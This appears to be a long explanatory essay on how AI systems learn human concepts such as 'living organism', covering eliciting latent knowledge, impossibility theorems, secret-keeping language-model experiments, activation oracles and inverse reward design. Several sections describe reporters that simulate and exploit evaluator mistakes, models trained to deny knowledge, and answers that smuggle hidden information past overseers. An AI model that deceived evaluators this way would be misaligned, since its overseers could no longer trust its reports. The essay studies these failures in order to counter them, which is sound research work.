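| Training: newt swims in still water | Alive | Alive | "Alive" | "Alive" |
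| Training: newt floats belly up | Dead | Dead | "Dead" | "Dead" |
| Later: current moves a dead newt | Dead | Alive | "Dead" | "Alive" |

The two reporters score equally in training because they give the same answers there. If a ranger mislabels a case, the human simulator can score higher because it reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues test training methods by having one person propose a method and another look for a plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. In a valid counterexample, the reporter's answer is clearly wrong and the predictor clearly "knows" better, for example because it correctly predicts the consequences of an event that the reporter's answer rules out. One counterexample is enough to reject a method, even though it shows only that the method might fail, not that it usually would. They set this strict standard because methods that work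 on today's systems may break down quickly once systems can outwit people.

### Better answers for training

One way to separate the two reporters is to train on cases that fool the ranger who watches the footage, with labels from someone who knows what happened. A second ranger could operate the pumps, secretly stage a deception and then label the result. Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault camera with 100 software weaknesses. The operator exploits the ninth, while the observer checks only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore gives wrong answers in training.

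A reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would still pass. The operator can only stage deceptions that a person can think of, so this reporter could match the direct translator on every training case. It would fail later if the system used a method no human understands.

The next proposal is to widen human understanding. AI assistants could do research and explain their findings to the operator, who could then stage and label more sophisticated deceptions. Even if the assistants were honest and competent, training a network could take far fewer resources than doing research that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds little to the resources needed to train the original system, so the assistants might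 reach that limit before they had explained everything the predictor uses. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed human possible within that limit.

Their last proposal of this kind, imitative generalisation, requires no research. A program would search directly for the change to the human's model of the world that most improves the human's predictions. Ideally, this change would add facts about muscle chemistry to the rangers' model and leave "newt" and "alive" in place. In the worst case, known as ontology mismatch, the best predictive model has no such variables, and the rangers could use it to forecast the footage but could no longer say whether anything in the footage was alive.

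Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our own world. People who watched it run might eventually see which parts correspond to tables and chairs, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. But nobody has described a procedure for recognising it in every possible model, so the rangers would again have to search for a reporter that fits their labels, and might again find the human simulator.

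### Kinds of mismatch, and cases set aside

The predictor may use a higher level of description than people do, as when the reserve's system replaces its records of individual deer with a map of their density. It may also use a lower level, such as atoms where people see solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this second case a helpful picture but don't consider it very likely. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither higher nor lower than ours and people might not recognise them as abstractions. They point to language models, whose internal workings were only partly recognisable in 2021.

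Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty in eliciting what a model knows. Other difficulties include predictors that contain goal-directed processes of their own.

They also restrict the problem to questions with a clear answer. If an AI system assembles something like a strawberry from scratch, the reporter doesn't have to say whether it really is a strawberry, but it should distinguish the object from one that grew on a plant. In another example, an AI system knows that viruses cause influenza and answers questions from people who blame miasma, or bad air. The researchers would like it to say "miasma" when an infection spread at a party and not when someone poisoned the guests, but they accept that the right answer is unclear.

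The restriction is reasonable for their purpose, because a drowned newt is dead by anyone's standard. But it means the managers could not use even a complete solution to find out whether a virus is alive. They could use it to find out whether viruses were multiplying in a deer, or whether the deer on camera was a recording, if the question made sense to them.

### Penalising the human simulator

When two reporters give the same answers in training, engineers can try to separate them by how they produce those answers. They usually penalize reporters for some feature that the human simulator should have to a greater degree.

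A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the translator only has to specify how human concepts appear in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a description of how people reason. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. Suppose simulating a ranger takes a million parameters, and translating "alive" takes 100 for each variable the predictor uses to describe a newt. With 1,000 variables, translation takes 100,000 parameters, so the penalty favours the translator. With a million variables, it takes 100 million, so the penalty favours the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question makes translation simpler but doesn't limit how complex it can become.

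**Computation time.** The human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. The translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, an advantage that might last as predictors grow. However, looking up an answer in a very large predictor, with perhaps ten trillion variables, could also take a long time. If the simulator can handle the training cases quickly, its computation time stays fixed while the translator's rises as the predictor grows. Engineers would need cases that were hard for the simulator and took the translator much less time. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might construct such a dataset, and they considered this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

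The human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor calculates last. The translator can often stop earlier, once the predictor has calculated what happens to the newt. A penalty could therefore count all the computation needed to produce the variables that a reporter reads.

This fails if the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose the system sends old recordings to the managers' screens before it decides whether to drain the pond. Once the recordings start, the managers are certain to believe the newts are alive, but whether the newts will survive is still undecided. A reporter could follow the predictor's calculation and answer "alive" as soon as it found that either the newts would live or the managers would think so. This rule often finishes sooner than one that waits for the truth, so the penalty can favour it.

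Christiano and colleagues consider two more penalties. One penalises reporters that work with many different predictors, because a human simulator needs only the footage, whereas a translator depends on one predictor's internal details. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for any other. The second penalises inconsistency. If the reporter mentions a dead newt in one case but not in a nearly identical case where the death is harder to see, it is probably simulating a human. A bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent, although this could take more computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument against the penalty far from conclusive.

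### What the prize entries added

Early the next year, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and paid out $274,000. Many entrants arrived at ideas the center had already considered, and it found a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

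The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI system, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should contain more useful information than a simulation of what people believe. But a reporter can also hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. Limiting the reporter to "yes" and "no" and requiring consistency makes this harder. When the footage fits several accounts of what happened, though, the reporter can still hide information in its choice of account.

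Another entrant proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen is too fast for the camera to catch, the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer remains "stolen". The penalty works if similar situations have similar internal states in the predictor. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, adding the equivalent of "not" is a tiny internal change with a large effect on the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers should change abruptly.

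The proposal most relevant to ontological drift is to train a series of reporters alongside gradually improving predictors. The first predictor may be simple enough that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter then needs only a small update. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor can acquire a second way of describing the world with no intermediate steps between it and the first. Suppose the reserve's predictor starts to use its density map for a few forecasts while it still tracks individual deer for the rest. The reporter now needs a way to handle the map, and simulating a ranger may be easier than learning to translate it. As the predictor comes to rely on the map, more of the reporter's answers become simulations, even though the reporter translated directly at the start.

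Some entrants hoped to extrapolate from better and better human evaluators to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It gives a model information during training about how reliable its evaluator is, then in use asks for answers that suit an ideal evaluator. One difficulty with such methods, already noted in the prize results, is that no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the examples don't determine what the model does when asked to satisfy one.

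### Whether labels can fix the meaning

Suppose someone found a reliable method. Given a narrow set of labelled cases, it would return a reporter that never wrongly answers yes to "Is this newt healthy?" and correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the set. The managers could add that case to the labels and run the method again. If they could always train another predictor with the information needed for a further case, the process would stop only when it had covered every case.

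How to classify some strange cases depends on what people value. If the system rebuilt a newt as its mirror image, down to the molecules, each organ would look normal, but the newt would starve because it could not digest ordinary food. A mirror-image fence post would still hold up a fence. To treat the change as serious for the newt and trivial for the post, a method needs information about why people care about each. The labels described only ordinary newts in ordinary conditions, so that information would have to come from another source.

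This argument leaves open the possibility of a reliable method. The process might slow down and stop after a modest number of cases. The reporter could also answer "unclear" when the category no longer applies, and the system could avoid plans that lead to such answers. But to label a mirrored newt "unclear" and not a rotated one, the reporter would already need some information about what matters in a newt. A predictor trained on people's writing might supply that information, but then the method would not rely only on the narrow set of labels.

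A reporter can also answer every training question correctly while using the wrong interpretation. Suppose the predictor has 100,000 internal variables that are each "on" or "off", none of them connected with life, and the rangers label 10 things as alive or not alive. Each variable has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all 10 labels by accident, so about 98 of them will. With 20 labels, probably no single variable will match them all. But a reporter could also check whether two variables agree. There are about five billion pairs, and about 4,800 of them would agree for exactly the things labelled alive.

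More labels and a preference for simple rules eliminate most such accidents, but not a reporter that predicts what the rangers would say and then selects an interpretation of the predictor that makes the statement true. This reporter technically translates the predictor's variables into English, but its answers still follow the rangers' beliefs.

A possible remedy is to train the reporter on the judgments of researchers who have traced how parts of the network work. Its score would then depend on the predictor's structure as well as on the rangers' answers. The researchers could begin early in the predictor's training and follow each category as it forms. They would have to keep up with changes such as the rotation of feature directions that Ge and colleagues observed. The reporter would also learn any consistent mistakes the researchers made.

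### The 2026 impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this discussion into mathematics. They represent the world as a diagram of variables linked by cause and effect, with extra nodes for the agent's decision and its score. The agent has its own version of this diagram, which represents its beliefs. If it observes $o$ and someone asks about a variable $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest if no other value seems more probable to the agent:

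$$P_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ P_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every }\hat y.$$

$P_A$ is probability according to the agent's own model. An answer is truthful if $Y$ has the value $y$. An honest answer can fail to be truthful, as when a football referee makes a wrong call after relying on a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time.

An agent is robustly capable over a set of conditions if it chooses the policy with the highest expected score in each. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that observes enough to determine the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty if developers could always recognise the truth. In practice, an evaluator has to judge the answers. In the simplest version, the agent scores 1 if it agrees with the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that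 always gives that guess is an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator.

Under Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Suppose a ranger labels 1,000 newts and marks 50 dormant ones as dead because they don't move. A capable agent that always answers honestly scores 950, and one that predicts the ranger's labels scores 1,000. If the ranger had instead pressed the wrong key 50 times at random, the agent couldn't predict which labels were wrong, and answering honestly would still be its best policy. The theorem covers almost all situations in which the agent makes one decision, its answer affects only its score, and the best policy depends on how the world works.

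Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. It states that training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. In the table of newts above, both goals favour the same answers in training but different answers when the current moves a dead newt. An agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere is therefore among the agents that do best in training, and an indifferent method may produce any of them.

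The theorem assumes indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem doesn't show that a simulator is likely, and it doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours honest agents. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues studied are attempts to find such a method, as are methods that examine an agent's internal workings. The paper's result is that correct feedback on an agent's answers can't guarantee honesty by itself, which is a weaker claim than its title makes.

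Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the world it describes, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch. If the reserve's predictor has no variable for "alive", the formula for honesty does not apply, because the agent assigns no probability to either answer. They suggest that in such cases it may be difficult even to define an honest answer.

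### Looking inside language models

Researchers can test methods of recovering a model's hidden knowledge by training the model to keep a secret that the researchers already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use information but deny having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed an instruction hidden in a coded part of the prompt. A third tailored its advice to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using various tools.

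The most successful tools relied on prompting rather than on the models' internals. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, the model completed the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Direct questioning mostly failed to reveal the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked notably better when combined with these methods.

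Tools that read a model's internal activity also helped, but less. One tool converts the activity in a middle layer into the words it makes most likely, and another splits the activity into features that people can describe. Both usually improved the smaller model's guesses, but not its guesses about the secret word when the researchers asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the tools find little in its activity. If the reserve's system can decline a question about the newts without using its model of the pond, reading its activity at that moment may also reveal nothing.

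The training procedure can make such tools look better than they are. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secrets left unusually strong traces, and the internal tools were unrealistically effective. Each model also acquired its secret in a single round of training. Knowledge that builds up over long and varied training may be more spread out and harder to read.

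Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model, the oracle, to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. In each of about a million training examples, the oracle described a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words that came before or after it. The researchers then applied the oracle to models that concealed information, a kind it had never encountered in training.

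The oracle recovered the coded instruction with 59 per cent accuracy, against 52 per cent for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. For the secret word, the figures were 21 and 4 per cent. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that used only a model's answers. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave it the difference between a model's activity before and after further training, and it could identify, for example, that the model had been trained to give risky financial advice. Adding more varied training data usually improved the oracle's performance. These results show that a trained reader can sometimes recover information that a model doesn't express.

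An activation oracle can also go wrong in the ways that Christiano and colleagues describe for reporters. Some of its training questions are about whether a statement is true, and people's labels for easy statements fit both "true" and "what people believe". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the activity of the models it is meant to inspect, in this case secret-keeping models, can also give it blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle at the reserve could therefore answer well about deer and oaks but fail to report on newts.

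*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes another method, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one component turns a model's activity into a description in words and a second reconstructs the activity from that description. This resembles the prize entrants' idea of rewarding answers that help another system reconstruct the predictor's state. The same objection applies in principle, because the wording could carry information that isn't part of its ordinary meaning.

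People already had words for all of these secrets, so the experiments provide little evidence about ontology mismatch. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, studied a closer problem, in which a concept missing from people's vocabulary can affect how their other concepts are related, so that they can't describe those relations consistently without it. For instance, rangers who had no concept of a virus might be unable to reconcile what they believed about "alive", "grows" and "spreads". Parisini and colleagues compared human concepts with the internal representations of large pretrained models and detected such conflicts in language and vision tasks. Adding the missing concept to a simpler, interpretable model rearranged its other concepts and brought them closer to the large model's.

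A test like this could show the reserve's managers that their categories leave out a distinction the system uses. They could then learn about viruses and ask the reporter better questions. But they would still have to decide whether they want viruses protected.

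## Teaching the intended category through feedback and written guidance

If the managers decide that viruses shouldn't be protected, they still have to teach the system that decision. If they haven't decided, a good question from the system could at least show them that they need to. In both cases, they can use examples, answers and written explanations, so nobody has to read the system's internal model.

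### Learning concepts as people do

People who learn a word from different examples usually apply it to much the same things, so a system that formed concepts as people do might need little correction. Kaj Sotala proposed building such a system in a 2015 workshop paper. The abstract cites evidence that the brain generates concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. If so, engineers might be able to build similar mechanisms into an AI system.

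The aim is to specify a concept without defining it. A reader of *My new paper*, the forum post that announced the work, compares this to teaching somebody about the moon by pointing at it instead of describing it very precisely. Pointing works only if the learner already groups things in roughly the way the teacher does.

In *Concept Safety*, Sotala (2015) suggests training for this similarity directly. Engineers would first train a classifier to recognise concepts in people's brain activity. They would then train the AI system to predict well while keeping its internal representations close enough to human ones for the same classifier to work on them.

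In the discussion of that post, Sotala considers whether the similarity might arise without special training. This could happen only if the same way of organising data were best for both brains and digital computers, and the brain had evolved something close to it. The brain combines sight and touch nearly optimally, but Sotala expects it to do worse at tasks that are recent in evolutionary terms, such as abstract mathematics. Microbiology is also recent, so human ideas about viruses may not be the ones a good learner would find.

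Even a close match between the learned category and the intended one might not last. One reader suggested attaching a component that puts the system's thoughts into words. Sotala replied that engineers might have to retrain this component constantly as the system's world model changed, without fully reliable training data, because nobody would know for sure what the changed concepts corresponded to. The reader proposed training the component and the system together, so that the wording adapts as the model changes. This could keep the wording up to date for deer, but it would not settle whether viruses count as living organisms.

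People don't extend a shared concept to new cases automatically. Everyone understood what it meant to own a field before there were aeroplanes, but once there were, courts and legislatures had to decide how far up the ownership went. A system with perfectly human concepts would face the same kind of question when it discovered viruses. Sotala's proposal was also still at an early stage in 2016, when Kumar's *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* described a recommended $20,000 grant for a literature review and experiments.

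### Labelled examples and near misses

The managers' choice of pictures to label matters more than the number they label. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It performed so well that the researchers became suspicious and found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. The network was telling them apart by brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and her colleagues a similar story about a classifier in his laboratory. It had learned to identify bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which differed because staff had made the slides on different days.

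One picture of an American tank in sunshine could have exposed the mistake, while a thousand more of Soviet tanks in sunshine would not have. In the same way, the reserve's managers could show the system near misses, things that resemble members of the category but lack something important. A plastic fern, for example, has the shape and colour of a living one but never grows.

A near miss is most informative if it lacks only one property. Suppose every living thing in the training pictures has cells, has genes, grows, copies itself and has a metabolism. A virus has genes and can copy itself in a host, but it lacks the other three properties. If the managers label it as non-living, the label doesn't show which absence mattered. It therefore doesn't settle how the system should classify *Sukunaarchaeum*, which has a cell but apparently almost no metabolism. Five labelled examples, each lacking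 a different property, would show which properties the category requires, but some of those examples may not exist in nature.

The managers can also never be sure they have labelled enough odd cases. Taylor and colleagues note that people may find such cases hard to judge, and that neural networks trained on many correctly labelled ones still get others wrong.

### Asking when candidate categories disagree

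The system could look for cases that its training leaves open, rather than relying on the managers to think of the right examples. Taylor and colleagues describe a method called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", in which the system keeps every candidate category that still fits the evidence. If all the candidates include a new thing, or all exclude it, the system classifies it accordingly. Otherwise, it asks a person and drops the candidates that the answer rules out.

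Suppose the reserve's system has two candidate definitions of "living organism", "has cells" and "copies itself, with or without a host". Both fit all the labelled pictures. When the system finds a virus, only the second definition includes it, so the system queries the managers, who answer that viruses don't count.

| Thing | Has cells | Copies itself | Do the candidates agree? | Result after the answer |
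|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Living |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Living |
| Virus | No | Yes | No | Not living |
| Self-copying program | No | Yes | No | Not living |
| Sterile mule | Yes | No | No | Living |
| Boulder | No | No | Yes | Not living |

One answer settles three doubtful cases, because only "has cells" remains. The managers would probably agree with the results for the mule and the program, although nobody asked them about either.

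The bacterium is more worrying because both candidates include it, so the system never asks about it and goes on protecting the bacteria in the troughs. The managers might have excluded viruses because they don't care about anything too small to see. That reason fits their answer as well as "has cells" does, but it was not on the system's list. If it had been, the system would have asked about bacteria next and discovered the problem.

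The guarantees for KWIK therefore depend on the list. With $N$ candidates that always give definite answers, the system needs to ask the managers at most $N-1$ questions, because each reply rules out at least one candidate. If one of the candidates is right and the managers never reply wrongly, the system makes no mistakes. But according to Taylor and colleagues, efficient methods exist only for simple kinds of candidate, such as short lists or weighted sums of a few features. A version that allows for no candidate being correct may need exponentially more replies as the number of features grows.

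Caution while waiting can also do harm. Suppose a virus is killing two deer a day, and the system could stop the outbreak by vaccinating the herd.

| Action | If viruses don't count | If viruses count |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate now | No further harm | Billions of viruses harmed |
| Wait for an answer | Two deer die each day | Two deer die each day |

A system that leaves every unclear case alone will wait for the managers to reply. If they take three days, six deer will die, and those deaths are harm under both candidates. By leaving the virus alone, the system accepts this certain harm to avoid one that may not exist.

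The managers' time is limited too. If the system finds 1,000 unfamiliar microbes in an afternoon and asks about each one, the managers will need nearly 17 hours to answer at a minute per question. The system could save them time by asking about groups, but it would have to choose the groups itself, using its own ontology.

### Training rival classifiers

The missing candidate in the reserve example suggests that a system should search for alternatives before it asks. One way to do this is to train several classifiers at once. Engineers reward them all for matching the labels, and also reward them for disagreeing about a large collection of unlabelled things. For two classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$, training would minimise

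$$\text{Err}(f_1)+\text{Err}(f_2)-\lambda\,\text{Dis}(f_1,f_2),$$

where Err is a classifier's error on the labelled pictures, Dis is how often the two disagree about the unlabelled things, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement is worth. The managers then look at some of the disputed cases and choose a classifier. Armstrong's images of paired digits, in which unlabelled mixed pairs reveal that the upper and lower digits are separate features, show why this can work.

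If the unlabelled collection includes bacteria, one classifier might learn "has cells" and another "large enough to see". If it contains only trail-camera pictures, there are no bacteria for the classifiers to label differently, so the engineers would be relying on luck to cover this important case.

The opposite problem is that the classifiers can disagree in too many ways. If the labelled ferns were all photographed in the morning, rewarding disagreement could produce a classifier that counts a fern as living only in photographs taken before noon. A manager would reject it at once, but each rejection uses up a question. If the labels leave ten independent yes-or-no distinctions open, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, and the managers see only two of them from a pair of classifiers.

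Choosing between classifiers also settles only the cases where they disagree. According to the introduction to an online series on concept extrapolation, training data is always insufficient, so a system must extend its key concepts beyond the data. Comparing rival classifiers reveals some of the possible extensions, but the others may still be unsafe.

### Categories that cover only clear cases

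A system could also avoid doubtful cases by using a narrow category. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. If it learns the simplest category that fits the examples, it may produce extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheaper and still qualify. The smallest category that fits would include only the original 10,000 screwdrivers, so the system couldn't make any new ones. The designers want something in between, which Taylor and colleagues call a conservative concept.

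One proposal is to train a second network to tell the system's products from real examples, and to train the system until the second network can't. This may be impossible for complicated objects. For example, the system might detect tiny differences in the shade of paint but have no way to mix the exact shade. Another proposal is to describe each example by a few important features and make new objects that match those features. However, the program that picks the features can miss some that matter and accept something strange as a good match.

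A third option builds on the method of asking by including only the things that every candidate category includes. Taylor and colleagues regard the whole subject as unsettled, and are not sure what makes a conservative concept reasonable or even whether conservative concepts form a single natural kind.

Using a narrow category is cautious when a system has to make something, but it can be dangerous when the system has to protect something. If the reserve's system bred newts for release, it could sensibly count only typical, healthy newts as successes. But if it protected only typical newts, it could crush an albino one without registering harm.

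The reserve therefore needs two boundaries. The system could actively care for things that are clearly living, freely move or destroy things that are clearly not, and leave everything in between to a ranger. This would protect the albino newt until somebody looked at it. But waiting would again cause harm, because a virus in the middle group would keep killing deer. Widening the middle group gives more protection against the system's mistakes about what is living, but makes the system less useful in an outbreak.

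### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The methods so far start from examples, but often the designers have also written down a goal, such as a score that the system should maximise. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat such a score as evidence about what its designers want, and interpret it in light of the situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

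Their method assumes that designers choose a score that leads to good behaviour in training. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designers wrote down for the various features of a situation, and $w^*$ the weights that would express what they really want. The probability that they would write $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\tilde\phi$ lists the average total of each feature when the system follows $\tilde w$ there, and $\beta$ measures how good the designers are at choosing weights. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from $\tilde w$ to the probability of each possible $w^*$.

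Suppose the reserve's managers give healthy deer a weight of 1 and don't mention viruses, which amounts to a weight of 0. In training, the system keeps ten deer healthy and never encounters a virus. The term in the exponent is then

$$w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi=10\,w^*_{\text{deer}}+0\,w^*_{\text{virus}}.$$

The managers would have written the same score whether or not they cared about viruses, so the system should conclude nothing from the zero about the true weight for viruses and should remain uncertain about it.

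Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, so the designer forgets to penalise it, but lava covers 5 per cent of the test map. A robot that follows the designer's scoring rule literally may drive through it. A robot using the method samples many scoring rules the designer might have meant and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them, which leads it around the lava.

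This worked reliably when the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it received only 50 numbers for each square of the map, with none reserved for lava. It still avoided the lava if the designer's score was a weighted sum of these numbers. All the methods did much worse if the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, and then based the score on its output. The classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. The reserve's formula has the same structure as this harder case, because its goal depends on the output of the learned function $L$.

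A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would steer around a giant pot of gold for the same reason it steers around lava. Its caution also depends on what it compares its options with. If the designers set the value of doing nothing to zero, the robot acts only when every sampled score favours acting. Under that rule, the system would not intervene in the outbreak, and the deer would die.

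Finally, the method can't find a true goal that is missing from its set of possibilities. If Lavaland's designers had described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those three numbers would have expressed what they wanted. An ontology without a suitable place for "newt" would cause the same problem in the reserve.

#### Adding questions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, address the remaining uncertainty by asking the designer to compare scores. In their example, Alice programs an assistant to buy flights. She adjusts its score until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because it has never wrongly chosen one. It then buys one on its next task. To learn what she wants, the assistant offers her two scores that both ignore stopovers. With one it would buy a $6 overnight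 flight, and with the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would choose neither flight if she could choose freely, but her preference for the second score shows that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid flying overnight.

Comparing imperfect options can therefore reveal preferences that the best option does not reveal. In simulations with 10,000 possible true scores, small sets of options led to better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. But the researchers simulated the human answers with the same model of human choice that the system used to interpret them, and real managers might answer less consistently.

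Other researchers have extended the method to several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate score for each environment, then infers one common score from all of them. The researchers tested this with real users. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a system that stores the environments it meets in use and asks about them in batches. In the meantime, it plans cautiously by assuming the worst sampled score or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. In grid-world experiments, it adapted quickly to features that were absent from earlier batches. But each square came with a list of its features, so the system didn't have to discover the equivalent of a virus for itself.

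More recent work still distinguishes a stated goal from a true one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken a system's learning wherever its stated reward is likely to be far from the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as an unknown quantity that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. Both papers assume that those preferences exist. The reserve's managers may have no preferences about self-copying programs, in which case there would be no true weight for the system to infer.

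### When people's judgments shift

All of these methods depend on people giving reasonably stable answers. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people's categories can widen simply because examples become rarer. In their first study, 21 students viewed 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

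The effect persisted when the researchers warned people, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent participants, although the shift was smaller in the group offered the bonus than in the group without instructions. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the category narrowed.

The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. In a study of 48 students, threatening faces became rare for one group and stayed as common as before for the other. The first group started to see milder faces as threats. In another study, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for experiments. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant as a remedy for itching that would actually make them itch. All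 seven studies used Harvard students, 342 in total, so the size of the shift could differ among trained rangers.

The reserve's system could cause such a shift by reducing serious injuries. Suppose that rangers review 100 incidents a month. At first, 50 are serious injuries, and the rangers label these and 10 others as harm, for a total of 60. A year later, only 6 are serious, but the rangers have become stricter and label 38 others as harm, for a total of 44. Serious injuries have fallen by 88 per cent, but recorded harm has fallen by only 27 per cent. A system that learns from the new labels may start to treat a briefly startled newt as injured. Friedl and colleagues proved that when a system can learn to predict mistakes in the labels, reproducing those mistakes can earn it a higher score than answering honestly.

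Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that telling people after each answer whether they were right reverses the shift. They analysed the answers of 51 people as the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent. People without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before, but those with feedback called fewer blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice how many of their mistakes are false alarms.

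Feedback therefore changes the direction of the error but doesn't make people's judgments constant. It also requires someone to know the right answer. The experimenters could choose an arbitrary midpoint between the colours and call one side blue, but the managers have no agreed midpoint between living and non-living things.

Engineers also can't assume that a learning system will shift the way its teachers do. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a small neural network on a similar task with correct labels. When one category became rare, the network favoured the common one and recognised only 61 per cent of the rare category's members. They also cite evidence that people's judgments of body size shift for women's bodies but not for men's, which suggests that the human effect depends on what is being judged, so rangers might widen "harm" but not "living organism".

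#### Disagreement and questions without an answer

When labellers disagree, developers often take a majority vote, which hides the disagreement from the system. Suppose 40 per cent of rangers would call viruses alive. A panel of three chosen at random would have a 35 per cent chance of voting that they are. With 25 rangers, the chance would fall to about 15 per cent. A larger panel gives a more repeatable label, but the system still learns only what most rangers think.

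Recording the 60–40 split would be more informative, because the system could then distinguish a virus, on which the rangers are split, from a boulder, on which everybody agrees. But a split vote can mean that rangers firmly disagree, or that most of them have never thought about the question and are guessing. More votes could help if they are guessing, since careless errors tend to cancel out, but can't settle a dispute about what the reserve is for.

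Agreement can be a limited safeguard. For their ethics study, Levari and colleagues asked 361 people to rate the proposals and used those on which the ratings varied least, yet students' judgments still shifted. The order and setting of the questions could matter even more when people have no settled view, such as on whether to protect self-copying programs. Labellers should at least be able to answer "undecided", so that the system passes the question to the managers instead of learning from a guess.

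### Written guidance

Labels record what people decided but not why. If people discovered that snails suffer or that viruses evolve, a system trained only on labels would have little basis for treating the two discoveries differently. Written guidance can supply the missing reasons.

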